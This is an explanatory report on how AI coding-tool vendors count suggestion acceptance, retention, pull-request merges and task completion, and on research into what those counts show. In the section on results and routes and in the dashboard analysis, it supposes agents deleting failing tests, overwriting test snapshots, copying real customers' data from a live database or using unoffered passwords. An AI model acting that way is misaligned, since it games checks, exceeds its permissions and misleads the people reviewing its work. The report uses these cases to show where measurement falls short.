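# Suggestion acceptance, pull-request merge and task completion rates as success signals for coding agents

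## How does code written by AI get into a product, and what is counted on the way?

The companies that sell and buy AI coding tools judge them largely by a few measures. *Acceptance rate* is the share of suggestions or edits shown to developers that they accept. *Retention* is the share of accepted code that remains unchanged or nearly unchanged after a stated time. *Merge rate* is the share of proposed changes that a project adds to its code. *Task completion rate* is the share of started tasks that count as done, though who or what decides this varies by product.

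These figures are easy to collect because software development already runs through systems that log nearly everything, including keypresses in an editor, test runs and clicks on a merge button. Each figure counts one kind of logged event. How much we can learn about the work from that count depends on what had happened by the time of the event and who had looked at the code by then.

### One change, from request to repair

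A bug on a theatre's website might stop people born on 29 February from signing up, because the function that checks dates of birth rejects that day. The fix is perhaps three lines long.

A customer complains, and someone on the team opens an *issue*, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requested changes. The theatre keeps its code on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where developers store code and work on it together. GitHub's *Event types* lists opened, assigned and closed among the actions that the platform records for an issue. Many requests never become issues. If a developer types "fix the leap-day bug" into an AI tool, the only record may be in that tool's logs.

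Then the code has to be written, and AI can help in two ways. A *coding assistant* suggests code, usually line by line in the editor. The developer begins a line, the rest appears in grey, and she presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. The product can log that it showed the suggestion, that she accepted it, and what she later did to the accepted lines. A *coding agent* carries out the task over many steps, editing files and running commands itself. The product can log the start and end of the session and every step in between. The log of those steps is the *session record*, which includes messages, commands, files read, tools called and their results.

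When the edit looks right, the developer or the agent makes a *commit*, a saved snapshot of the change with an author, a time and a short message. A *push* then sends one or more commits to the shared *repository*, which stores the project's code and its history. GitHub logs both commits and pushes.

The push usually sets off the *automated tests*, small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. A test for the date function might use 29 February 2004, which existed, and 29 February 2003, which did not. GitHub shows the result as a status check, which *About status checks* describes as pending, passing or failing. A project can require certain checks to pass before anyone merges the change. Other software can subscribe to these events, and GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* includes a message sent when a check has finished and has a conclusion.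 Anyone with write permission to a repository can also set the state of any status check in it, so a green tick records that some account or process reported a pass. Usually the tests did run and pass, but the reported pass alone does not establish that, or show whether the tests were any good.

The next step is the *pull request*, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code from one branch, a separate line of work on the repository, into another. Opening a pull request is an event, and a second person normally gets involved at this point. In the *review*, a colleague reads the change, comments on particular lines, and approves it or asks for changes. The platform logs the comments and the verdict. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes five tabs the reviewer can work from, none of which is a session record: the description and discussion, the commits, the results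 of the checks, the findings of automated code scanners, and the *diff*, which lists the lines added and removed.

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, reproduce a real case of this exchange. GitHub Copilot's agent took on an issue, wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent answered with a follow-up commit and a reply. Not every agent could respond to review comments this way when the paper was written.

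*Merging* adds the change to the branch it was meant for, usually the project's main code. A pull request can also be closed without merging or stay open. Some merge rates therefore divide merges by all pull requests opened, while others divide by only those no longer open. An agent whose unwanted pull requests stay open for months has a higher merge rate under the second method, which leaves them out.

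At this point the theatre's customers still cannot sign up. They get the merged code in a *release*, when the team puts a new version on the live site, minutes or months later. The event to log is this deployment. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes the whole path, called the "software development life cycle", as running from planning through coding, testing and release. If the fix later turns out to accept 30 February as a date, someone has to write another fix or undo the merge. GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains that undoing a merge creates a new pull request, while the original keeps its status as merged. So a team that merges a mistake and then merges its reversal adds two to its count of merged pull requests.

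### Assistants and agents

With an assistant, the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. She may decide carelessly, but she sees the lines moments after the tool produces them, before it has done much else.

An agent may take many actions before anyone reviews its work. According to Li and colleagues, agents can usually read and write files, search the code, build the program, run its tests and operate the version-control system, which stores the commits. Fixing the leap-day bug might take forty such actions, several of them dead ends. Some products ask permission before risky commands, and some developers watch the steps as they happen. Still, a developer who says yes at the end is giving one answer to the whole session, and she may well base it on the diff alone.

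A product's name alone does not show which kind of tool a figure describes. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how far coding agents had spread on GitHub, gives GitHub Copilot as its example of "traditional" code completion, while Li and colleagues count it among their five agents, alongside OpenAI Codex, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Copilot does both jobs, so an "acceptance rate for Copilot" could refer to either.

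The difference also affects who can study what. An accepted completion looks like code the developer typed, while agents tend to leave explicit traces, such as a co-author line on a commit or a pull request of their own. *Agentic Much?* searched 129,134 projects for such traces and estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% had adopted a coding agent, which it considered very high for a technology only a few months old. Li and colleagues gathered 932,791 pull requests by the five agents they studied, from 116,211 repositories, with a cutoff of 1 August 2025. For 33,596 of these, all from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars (a rough sign of popularity), the dataset also includes comments, review verdicts, diffs and a timeline of events.

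Outsiders can therefore study merges in bulk, whereas acceptance figures mostly have to come from vendors or from employers who can see the tool's logs. The public AIDev tables on agents' pull requests include each one's description, commits, reviewer comments and whether it merged, but not the commands the agent ran before its first commit.

### Result and route

The *result* of a task is what is there when the agent stops, including the changed files, the test outcomes and any message that the job is finished. The *route* is the series of actions the agent took to get there. A route is *objectionable* if the user or the people affected would reject it if they knew about it, even when the result looks right. The objectionable action may be in the code, such as deleting a test that keeps failing, or outside it, such as using a password that nobody offered the agent.

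Suppose two agents write the same three-line fix for the leap-day bug. One works it out from the function and its tests, while the other copies real customers' birth dates from the live database to test the fix. The tests pass for both, a reviewer would have the same grounds for approving either, and each counts as one merged change.

A deleted test, however, appears in the diff, so a reviewer who reads that far may refuse the merge.

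### How much of this there is

GitHub published *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on its own traffic, on 28 October. It reports that agents started 17% of the platform's pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) gives that total for September and puts it at about six times March's.

GitHub counts a pull request towards the 40% if its first draft came from an agent that GitHub could detect, whether or not the pull request was merged. A person may have rewritten the draft afterwards, so the figure does not mean that agents wrote 40% of the lines of code. GitHub also treats the figure as a minimum, because it cannot distinguish an agent from a developer when the agent works under the developer's own account and leaves no signature. Attribution is imperfect even in GitHub's event messages.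 These name a "sender", but GitHub warns programmers not to assume that this is always the person who caused the event, and it fills in a placeholder account called "ghost" when it cannot tell.

Rough arithmetic suggests how much the count of detected agents might understate their use. If the 110 million pull requests with a detected agent in September were a little over 40% of the total, the platform had at most about 275 million that month. In March, a sixth as many had a detected agent and made up 17% of the total, which was therefore about 108 million. Pull requests with no detected agent would then have risen from around 90 million to as many as 165 million in six months. The inputs are rounded, and the true rise may be smaller. But it would be odd for developers working unaided to have sped up that much in half a year, so undetected agents may well account for a good part of the rise.

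EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) adds that GitHub saw activity increase around June. The company pointed to better models, wider use of agent tools and more agents running in the cloud, but didn't single out one as the cause. Users merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the twelve months to 30 September, about 3.5 million a day; Rojas gives 402 million for the year two years earlier. The totals generally include private as well as public repositories, so they cover much more than outside researchers can collect.

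Microsoft executive Jay Parikh said at the conference where GitHub presented its new products that week, "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters." EconoTimes points out that the Octoverse figures count activity on GitHub and do not measure the quality or usefulness of the software.

Reviewers have to check all these proposals, and the ones from agents tend to touch more files. Rojas reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, against 79% of those with no detected agent. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied review inside companies using 300 million logged work events from 718 firms on one engineering analytics platform. They used differences in when firms took up AI tools to separate the tools' effect from the general trend. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did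 not fully carry through to the firms' software output. With agents, the bottleneck was review. Reviews took longer, drew more comments, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. This is some evidence that reviewers don't simply approve agents' work without scrutiny, at least on average and in firms that pay for an analytics platform. An agent's merged pull request may therefore include a good deal of work that a human reviewer prompted.

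## What exactly do the vendors' dashboards count?

A company that pays for an AI coding tool usually gets an administrator's dashboard, and often an *API* that lets its own programs fetch the same figures. The dashboards for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin use many of the same terms, but the vendors apply them to different events. The same work can produce a 100% acceptance rate in one product and leave the rate unchanged in another.

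### Accepting a suggestion

The narrower of Copilot's two acceptance measures is the dashboard's *code completion acceptance rate*. GitHub calculates it by dividing the number of inline, grey-text suggestions that users accepted by the number shown.

The API has a broader count, `code_acceptance_activity_count`, which also covers code from Copilot's chat panel. It rises by one each time a user takes a built-in accept action, and GitHub includes "apply to file", "insert at cursor", "insert into terminal" and the Copy button. Copying the same code with Ctrl+C doesn't count. The total can therefore include code that a developer copied only to show a colleague a suspected problem, and omit code that a developer copied by keyboard and used in full.

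This broader count has no natural denominator, because GitHub counts Copilot's outputs by distinct block of code but counts acceptances by user action. Copying one block from an answer with three gives one acceptance against three outputs, but clicking Copy twice on that block would apparently give two acceptances. GitHub also doesn't treat copying as a sign of adoption, so someone who uses Copilot daily, but only by copying code out of the chat, stays in the group that the dashboard labels "passive users".

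When Copilot's agent writes directly into a developer's files, GitHub labels the activity `agent_edit` and leaves it out of the suggestion-based metrics. "Lines suggested" excludes agent edits but "lines added" includes them, so dividing lines added by lines suggested does not give an acceptance rate. Suppose Copilot suggests 100 lines while a developer types, she accepts 30 of them, and an agent then writes 400 lines into her files. GitHub would record 430 lines added against 100 suggested.

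GitHub nonetheless recommends that managers use the trend in acceptance rate to judge whether developers trust Copilot's output. In a team that has handed most of its coding to agents, the dashboard's rate covers only the coding that developers still do by hand.

Anthropic does the opposite and bases its rate on agent edits. Claude Code's *suggestion accept rate* is the percentage of times users accept the code edits it proposes. Anthropic says this includes edits made with three of the agent's tools: Edit, which changes existing files; Write, which writes whole files; and NotebookEdit, which changes notebooks. Because the rate is based on how many times users accept edits, a one-line edit appears to count as much as a 300-line one. The definition does not mention changes the agent makes to files by running commands.

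Anthropic also doesn't say how it counts edits that an agent makes under standing permission, without asking each time. Counting them as accepted would make the rate rise as more users stop checking individual edits, while leaving them out would limit the rate to users who still check.

Cursor reports inline completions and agent edits separately. For Tab, its inline completion, Cursor's *Usage Analytics* gives the number of suggestions shown and accepted, regardless of how many lines each one changes. For the agent, the dashboard shows how much code it edited and whether the user accepted the changes. Cursor's *Analytics API* gives the number of diffs and lines the agent suggested and the number of each that users accepted. The acceptance rate depends on the unit. In the sample data for one day, users accept 98 of 145 diffs, or 68%, but 980 of 1,250 lines, or 78%.

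Another sample in the same documentation shows a developer with 51,092 lines of agent code suggested and 61,709 accepted, a "line acceptance ratio" of about 1.21. The numbers are only illustrative, and Cursor does not explain them, but readers should find out how the ratio can exceed one before treating it as the share of suggestions accepted.

OpenAI's *Governance* says that the compliance exports for Codex leave out the acceptance rate because it would be "almost 100% since users usually accept the change first". This is a good reason, because if people accept nearly everything and only then decide what to do with it, the rate will be much the same for good code and bad. OpenAI also leaves out lines of code generated, which it calls a noisy proxy for productivity that can encourage the wrong behaviour.

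Line counts have nevertheless returned since then. In May 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* announced Codex analytics for administrators that include the number of accepted lines of code. Datadog, a monitoring company, documents its connection to the Codex figures in *OpenAI Codex*, which lists the lines added and removed each day that are "attributable to Codex". It doesn't include a count of suggestions or rejections for comparison, or give a rule for attributing a line.

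### From accepted lines to merged lines

Counts of accepted lines can include code that developers later delete. Anthropic defines Claude Code's *lines of code accepted* as the lines that users accepted in their sessions, and says the total excludes rejected suggestions but does not track later deletions. If a developer accepts 50 lines and then accepts a 50-line replacement, the total should rise by 100. Copilot's *lines added* likewise counts lines that went into the editor. Its *lines deleted* currently counts deletions made by agent edits, so it leaves out agent code that a developer deletes by hand.

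None of the five vendors documents a retention rate. Anthropic and Cursor come closest, because both try to trace AI-written lines into the project's shared history. Anthropic does this when someone merges a pull request, and Cursor when someone makes a commit.

Anthropic calls its version *contribution metrics*. After a merge, the software works through these steps:

1. It takes the added lines from the pull request's diff.
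2. It looks for Claude Code sessions that edited matching files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it.
3. It *normalises* the lines to remove superficial differences. It trims the space at the ends, collapses repeated spaces into one, standardises quotation marks and puts everything in lower case.
4. It compares the pull request's lines with what Claude Code wrote, using "multiple strategies" that Anthropic does not describe.
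5. It does not credit Claude Code with code that developers have substantially rewritten, which means a difference of more than 20%.
6. It counts the *effective lines*, those with more than three characters after normalisation, and ignores empty lines and lines with only brackets or trivial punctuation.

Normalising lets lines match despite trivial changes, such as when the developer's editor switches the agent's double quotation marks to single ones. Anthropic doesn't explain why the window runs past the merge. A session that starts the next day cannot have written the merged code, but the extra time may allow for records that arrive late.

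Before comparing anything, the software excludes files it treats as automatically generated, including lock files (which record the exact versions of third-party software a project uses), build directories, minified code and *test fixtures* (stored data that tests rely on, such as snapshots of the correct output). It also excludes lines longer than 1,000 characters.

These rules make sense for measuring how much code a tool contributed, but they can miss changes that weaken tests. If an agent cannot get a test to pass and overwrites the stored snapshot with the program's current output, the change adds no lines to the count because the snapshot is in an excluded file. If the agent deletes the failing test instead, the deletion isn't counted either, because the matching covers only added lines. In both cases, the pull request still counts as written with Claude Code if some other line matches.

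*PRs with CC*, short for pull requests with Claude Code, counts merged pull requests that contain at least one line written with the tool. A thousand-line change with one such line counts the same as a change that Claude Code wrote entirely. The dashboard divides this count by all merged pull requests to give a percentage. The percentage leaves out pull requests that the team rejected, so it is not a merge rate, though it is easy to confuse with one.

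Anthropic describes these figures as deliberately conservative and an underestimate of the tool's impact, which is plausible given how much the rules exclude. Overcounting also looks possible, because the matching ignores which branch a pull request came from, and Anthropic does not document how it treats a common line that the agent and a developer each wrote independently in the same file. The metrics also leave out some work entirely, including repositories on GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted version of GitHub, and work by organisations that have chosen zero data retention.

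When Cursor's inline completion or agent suggests code, Cursor stores a *signature* of each line on the user's computer. When the same author later commits code, Cursor compares the stored signatures with those of the added and deleted lines in the commit and attributes the matches to AI. Only the resulting line counts leave the computer.

Changes to the code seem more likely to break Cursor's signatures than Anthropic's matching. Cursor warns that automatic code formatting may invalidate the signatures, and it documents neither a rewrite limit nor a time window. Code written with its command-line tool has to be committed on the machine where it was written, because the signatures stay there.

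Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* defines non-AI lines as the total lines in a commit minus the AI lines, with a floor of zero. If a commit adds 120 lines, of which 50 match the inline completion and 40 match the agent, Cursor reports 30 non-AI lines. The developer may have typed some of those 30, but others may have come from a rival AI tool, or from Cursor itself before a formatter rearranged them. The dashboard's label for these lines, "Other", is better than "non-AI" because the method can't establish that they were written without AI.

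The two pages also differ on which lines the software tracks. The dashboard documentation describes a log of every AI line *suggested* to the user, while the API documentation defines its two AI sources as completions and agent edits that the user *accepted*. It is therefore unclear whether Cursor counts a line as AI-written if a developer rejects it and then types it herself. Cursor also warns that an amended commit may appear twice.

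### Pull requests, sessions and tasks

GitHub gives each company daily counts of pull requests created, reviewed and merged, with the median time in minutes from creation to merge. It also counts the suggestions that reviewers made and those that someone applied. Most of these figures have a general version and a Copilot version. The Copilot count of pull requests created covers those opened by Copilot's *cloud agent*, which works on GitHub's servers. A pull request that a developer opens herself goes only into the general count, even if she used Copilot in her own editor.

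These fields do not include a merge rate, and calculating one from them takes some care. GitHub counts a pull request as created on the day it opens and as merged on the day it merges. If the cloud agent opens ten pull requests on Monday and two on Tuesday, and the team merges eight of them on Tuesday, dividing Tuesday's merges by Tuesday's openings gives a merge rate of 400%. The mismatch matters less over a longer period. The fields also omit pull requests closed without merging, so a company that wants to know what share of its no-longer-open pull requests were merged has to get that count elsewhere. The median time to merge covers only merged pull requests, so one that has sat ignored for three months does not lengthen it.

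Other figures are ratios based on merged pull requests. GitHub's *adoption multiplier* is the ratio of the average number of pull requests merged by more engaged Copilot users to the average for passive users. In GitHub's example, averages of 20 and 10 a month give a multiplier of 2. Claude Code's *PRs per user* divides all pull requests merged in a day by the number of daily active users. If a team merges 30 pull requests on a day with 15 active users, the figure is 2. If five of those users stop using Claude Code and the team still merges 30, the figure rises to 3.

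Anthropic's *Claude Code usage analytics* describes a similar figure as pull requests *opened* per user, so it is unclear from the two pages which event is counted. The same article mentions a tab of estimates, including cost per commit and annual value, whose inputs the customer can adjust. Anthropic's *Comprendere l'impatto di Claude Code con le metriche di contribuzione*, which announced the contribution metrics, calls pull requests an incomplete measure of developers' speed but says the company has found them "a close proxy" for what engineering teams care about.

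Cursor counts one agent each time an agent is started on Cursor's servers. For these agents, it also shows the pull requests opened and merged, and the lines of code written and merged.

Cognition's counts for Devin suit a product that people mostly give whole tasks. *Get Session Metrics* includes the number of sessions created and the number with merged pull requests, both broken down by size from extra small to extra large. Dividing the sessions with merged pull requests by the sessions created would give a rough success rate per session. However, a session where someone only asked Devin to investigate a bug would count as a failure, because it had nothing to merge.

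Cognition's *Get Usage Metrics* describes counts of sessions, searches and pull requests opened, closed and merged. The sample response in the Japanese version, *使用量メトリクスを取得*, includes only created and merged pull requests. It omits the closed ones, which would supply one of the two possible denominators for a merge rate. Cognition's *Metriche di utilizzo*, the Italian page for an earlier version of the API, warns that only the GitHub app integration provides detailed pull-request statistics. For self-hosted GitLab, Devin's record of merged pull requests updates once a day.

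OpenAI mostly counts use. Its Codex figures include threads (conversations), turns (the user's messages in them) and credits spent. They also include the pull requests Codex reviewed for other people, the comments it left and the reactions to those comments, but not whether Codex's own pull requests merged. Datadog instead infers which pull requests had AI help from a daily signal that an engineer has used Codex.

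Codex is also the only product here that counts finished tasks. Another version of OpenAI's *Governance* describes a daily export of cloud "tasks completed" but doesn't define completion. Datadog lists completed turns, and a turn seems to count as completed if the agent only finished responding.

### Two hundred lines, counted five ways

All of these definitions can be applied to one example job, in which an agent writes 200 new lines of ordinary code. The developer accepts them all, then deletes 120 and rewrites another 30 so heavily that little of the original is left. She then merges a pull request that adds the remaining 80 lines to the project, 50 of them as the agent wrote them.

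In this example, the developer edits the code before she commits it and merges it within a week, and none of the lines are trivial or duplicates. Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex run on her computer and she opens the pull requests, while Devin opens its own.

| Product | Counts from the agent's work | Counts from the commit or merge |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 200 lines added, none suggested; completion acceptance rate unchanged | 1 pull request merged, but none in the cloud agent's count |
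| Claude Code | All edits accepted (100%); 200 lines accepted | 1 merged pull request with Claude Code; probably 50 lines |
| Cursor | 200 lines suggested and 200 accepted | 50 AI lines and 30 others in the commit |
| Codex | At least 1 thread and 1 turn; probably 200 accepted lines | No merge count; rule for attributing lines not stated |
| Devin | 1 session | 1 pull request created and merged; 1 session with a merged pull request |

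A quarter of the agent's lines survived as written, or 40% if the rewritten ones count. The table gives neither figure. Someone with access to all of Claude Code's numbers could divide 50 merged lines by 200 accepted ones and get the correct 25% for this job. The same calculation would be less reliable for a whole company, because some accepted lines may be in repositories that the contribution metrics don't cover, or may not be merged until the following month.

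Several entries depend on points that the documentation leaves open. For Copilot, the table assumes that approving an agent's edit adds nothing to the broader acceptance count, which fits GitHub's statement that the suggestion-based metrics exclude agent edits. For Claude Code, it assumes that the 20% limit applies to each line separately, though Anthropic does not specify the unit. If the software compares larger blocks, the 30 rewritten lines could put some of the unchanged lines near them over the limit, and the count would fall below 50.

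Cursor's result depends on when the developer commits. Suppose she first commits all 200 AI lines, then makes a second commit that removes 150 of them and adds her 30 rewritten ones. The two commits add 230 lines in total, and AI's share is 87%. If she had committed once at the end, the share would have been 63% for the same finished code. Claude Code's count should not change, because Anthropic compares sessions with the pull request's overall diff.

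The counts also depend on the kind of agent. If Copilot's cloud agent had written the code and opened the pull request, GitHub would have added one to the agent's counts of pull requests created and merged. The 200 lines would not appear in the code generation dashboard, which covers only lines added or deleted in the editor.

### Which events have a count

Documentation for these products changes quickly. GitHub announced in July 2026 that its Copilot usage metrics reports now include lines suggested by Copilot's command-line tool (*Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports*, 2026), although the main usage dashboard's charts still omit that tool. OpenAI will replace the Codex daily usage feed on 15 December 2026 with one that also covers ChatGPT, according to *Codex*, the documentation of Antenna, another analytics company. The comparison below reflects the documentation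 as of early December 2026.

| Kind of event | Copilot | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts a suggestion or edit | Yes, without agent edits | Yes | Yes | Accepted lines only | None listed |
| AI-written lines reach a commit or merge | No | At merge | At commit; at merge for cloud agents | Rule not stated | None listed |
| Pull request opened | Yes | Unclear | Cloud agents only | No | Yes |
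| Pull request merged | Yes | Yes | Cloud agents only | No | Yes |
| Task or turn completed | No | No | No | Yes, without a test of success | None listed |
| Command run by the agent | No | No | No | No | None listed |
| File read by the agent | No | No | No | No | None listed |
| Password or other credential used by the agent | No | No | No | No | None listed |
| Test altered or deleted, as a separate event | No | No | No | No | None listed |

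None of the documented success counts include the last four kinds of event, though a few figures are related to them. Copilot's acceptance count includes inserting a suggested command into the terminal, but it doesn't show whether anyone then ran the command. Cursor counts how often a team uses each external tool connected to the product, such as 245 uses of a tool called `read_file` on one sample day. It presents this as a measure of adoption, and doesn't give file names or link the uses to the edits that followed. The "commands" in the same API are Cursor features such as "explain" and "refactor", not terminal commands. OpenAI offers a count of access-token use, but these tokens let people's scripts sign in to Codex, and the count would not include Codex trying a database password it found in a file.

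The dashboards count changes to tests as changes to ordinary code. When Copilot's agent deletes a failing 12-line test in the editor, GitHub adds 12 to the lines deleted, just as it would for 12 lines of unneeded code. Some vendors keep more detailed session logs or classify sessions by type of work, but they do not use those records in their counts of accepted code and merged pull requests.

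## What does it show when a developer accepts code and keeps it?

Acceptance rate gained much of its credibility from a study by GitHub's own staff. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) examined which events logged by Copilot best matched how productive developers felt when using it. At the time, Copilot only completed code in the editor, and participants were using it in a free preview.

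In early 2022, GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 Copilot users. The paper reports 2,631 responses, of which the team could match 2,047 to usage data. Respondents rated twelve statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement was that they were more productive with Copilot, and others covered frustration, staying in the flow and getting through repetitive work faster. The team averaged the twelve ratings into a single productivity score.

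They then compared that score with what each respondent had done in the editor over four weeks. Besides acceptance, they measured retention, which they called persistence and defined as the share of accepted completions that were still unchanged after 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 5 minutes and 10 minutes. A looser version also counted completions as "mostly unchanged" if the edits came to less than 33% by *Levenshtein distance*, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. They reasoned that a developer wastes time both reading a wrong completion and deleting it, and acceptance doesn't measure the time spent deleting.

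| Measure | Average across users | Correlation with productivity score |
|---|---|---|
| Shown completions that the user accepted | 26% | 0.24 |
| Accepted completions mostly unchanged after 30 seconds | 86% | 0.07 |
| Accepted completions mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 76% | 0.04 |
| Accepted completions exactly unchanged after 30 seconds | 64% | 0.06 |
| Accepted completions exactly unchanged after 10 minutes | 46% | 0.00 |
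| Shown completions accepted and exactly unchanged after 10 minutes | 12% | 0.17 |

The result surprised the team. Acceptance rate correlated only weakly with the scores (0.24, which on its own accounts for about 6% of the variation), but the share of accepted code that developers kept intact barely correlated with them. Developers who kept a large share of everything Copilot showed them did tend to feel more productive (last row). Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a completion can be useful as a template to rework, and may then help more than an obvious line that only saves a few keystrokes.

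These results concern how productive developers felt. The study did not check whether the accepted code was correct or whether anyone finished sooner, and the paper acknowledges that perceived productivity may differ from actual productivity. It cites an earlier comparison in which developers liked Copilot but took about as long to finish their tasks with it as without it. It also warns against treating acceptance as the goal, because a product that cut each suggestion in half and offered the halves separately would probably raise its acceptance rate without helping anyone. The paper recommends acceptance rate for jobs like comparing small changes to the model, but does not recommend it as the sole test of quality.

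Companies have also used acceptance rate to judge rollouts of coding assistants. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rollout at a business-data company with more than 400 developers. Copilot's effect on productivity seemed hard to measure after a short time, so the company used acceptance rate, on GitHub's recommendation and citing the 2022 study. Over 26 days in November and December 2024, its developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines.

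Those two rates imply that accepted suggestions contributed, on average, about half as many lines as rejected ones contained. Either developers preferred short suggestions or they took only part of the long ones, which Zoominfo counts as a full acceptance. "A third" and "a fifth" are both fair answers to how much of Copilot's output the team uses, but neither rate measures whether the code worked.

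Acceptance rates also change for reasons that have little to do with the tool. Zoominfo's rate usually rose at weekends, which the company could not explain. Ziegler and colleagues had found the same pattern among American users, who accepted 21.2% of completions in weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Much of the difference was due to who was working, since people who do more of their coding at weekends accept more completions. People also accept less than usual when they code outside their normal hours.

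### Feeling productive and saving time

Later surveys support the limited 2022 finding. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, notes that developers who accept more suggestions generally report feeling more productive and more satisfied. It is harder to determine how closely those feelings track anything else.

In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) asked developers at the bank BNY Mellon how satisfied they were with Copilot and how much time it saved them, and got 2,989 responses. About 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, yet around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied but saved only about half an hour a week, while more than 100 saved at least two hours and were neutral or unhappy. The time savings are the developers'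 own guesses. Chen and colleagues considered using acceptance rates as a more direct measure, but could not get them reliably for all the engineers.

They also interviewed eleven employees about what productivity should include. Some of the factors employees named, such as how easily a colleague can review the code, would become apparent soon after the developer accepts it. Others, such as whether developers keep building expertise and still feel that the work is theirs, might take years to become apparent, and no acceptance event could record them.

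Editor logs are also inconclusive. *Evolving with AI* (2026) paired a survey with logs from developers' editors. In the survey, 82.3% said that AI tools had made them more productive. In the logs, the study measured productivity by the number of characters typed, which rose over time for both AI users and non-users, though at distinctly different rates. That is an odd measure here, since a developer who accepts a whole function from the tool has less to type.

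*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of the field, counted 187 different markers of productivity or closely related concepts, of which a single study typically uses about five. Reported effects were often positive, especially in studies that relied on people's perceptions rather than objective measures or statistical tests. Field experiments that give AI tools to randomly chosen developers also have mixed results. According to the Microsoft study, some found no significant change in merged pull requests, while another found a significant rise. A high acceptance rate is therefore some evidence that a developer is satisfied, but satisfaction is only weak evidence about output.

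### Pressing Tab without reading

Acceptance would be stronger evidence about the code if developers reliably read what they accept. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Tab or Not to Tab* with Clover, a completion tool they built to occasionally suggest a deliberately wrong line. For example, a student who needs `count++` might see `count--`. Accepting the wrong line counts as failing an attention check. The analysis covers 55 students in a first-year Java course at Temple University, who had an hour to solve one problem and did not know about the planted lines.

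Students who pressed Tab more often accepted a larger share of the planted lines (correlation 0.73). Their Tab rate was almost unrelated to how many of the 26 tests their finished program passed (−0.10). Students who spent longer looking at suggestions accepted somewhat fewer of the planted lines (−0.26), but they did no better on the task.

Part of the 0.73 correlation is automatic, because a student who presses Tab at everything will accept the planted lines too, and those acceptances also raise the Tab rate. But a student who read each line could have accepted many good ones and still rejected the bad ones, and a correlation that high suggests few did. Failing the checks was only weakly associated with worse results on the task (−0.17), perhaps because students can repair a wrong line later.

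The students were beginners working with one-line suggestions, and experienced developers may well be more careful. The study also defined acceptance more strictly than most products do. If a student pressed Tab and immediately edited the line, Clover recorded a rejection. Students did this 17.7 times on average, compared with 17.1 Tab acceptances without an immediate edit, so a product that counts every Tab press would have reported about twice as many acceptances.

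### When the edit is already in the file

A coding agent may edit files directly, without first offering a suggestion to accept. According to *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), the user can then let the edits through automatically by carrying on with the next prompt, click "Accept All", accept the changes file by file, or override them by rejecting or rewriting them. The first three all leave the agent's code in place, so an "accepted" edit may be one that the developer studied, one of twenty accepted with a single click, or one she never opened.

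In the same study, agent users who reviewed each file understood the resulting program better than those who let edits through automatically. Reviewing file by file may not be the whole cause, since people who choose to review carefully might have understood the program better anyway. Even the careful reviewers understood their programs less well than the average person who had worked with a chatbot instead.

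Data from Cursor suggest that accepting code without reading it is becoming common. A chart in its spring 2026 Developer Habits Report shows the share of AI-written code that goes in without a manual check rising from about 10% to about 40%. *How are coding agents changing software engineering?*, a video in which a Cursor presenter reads through the report, also describes this as a share of AI changes and gives the latest figure as 36%. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, instead describes a rise in the share of *developers* who let agents create commits without a manual step and no longer check the code themselves. That seems to be a misreading, since the newsletter's own heading also refers to the share of AI changes.

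The share of changes accepted without review can be much larger than the share of developers who skip review. Suppose nine developers make ten changes each and check every one, while the tenth runs agents all week and lets 60 changes through unchecked. Then 10% of the developers account for all the unreviewed changes, which are 40% of the total. Cursor's users are that uneven, according to Gergely, who gives the median as about 700 lines of AI code a week, against 30,000 to 40,000 for the top 1%.

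A colleague may still read code in the pull request after it was committed without a manual step, and the Cursor presenter expects most teams to require this for compliance and quality. But the figure does undermine the idea that the developer who started the work approved it line by line. The heaviest users would struggle to do so. Cursor reports that 86.6% of users in its most engaged tenth had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and that top tenth.

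Of the 202 developers who answered the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write. The survey also asked how often they approve an agent's requests to act, such as running a privileged command, without looking closely. Among the careful reviewers, 61% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How carefully developers say they review code is therefore a poor guide to how closely they check an agent's requests. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more requests without close review.

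If users usually accept a change first, as OpenAI says they do with Codex, the decision that matters is whether they later keep the code or remove it.

### The first hour, and the first commit

Checking whether accepted code is kept should catch some of the bad suggestions that developers accept too quickly. Cursor reports that the share of accepted AI lines still present after 60 minutes rose from about 76% to about 81% in 2026.

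An hour is long enough for a developer to run the program and see it crash, but usually too short for a colleague to review the code and much too short for a customer to complain. The presenter in Cursor's video concedes that the right duration is debatable, and he doesn't treat the rise as proof of better code. He concludes that code is "very sticky" and gives this as a reason to worry about adding so much of it. Unreviewed changes were also becoming more common, so the increase could come from better models, developers reading less, or both.

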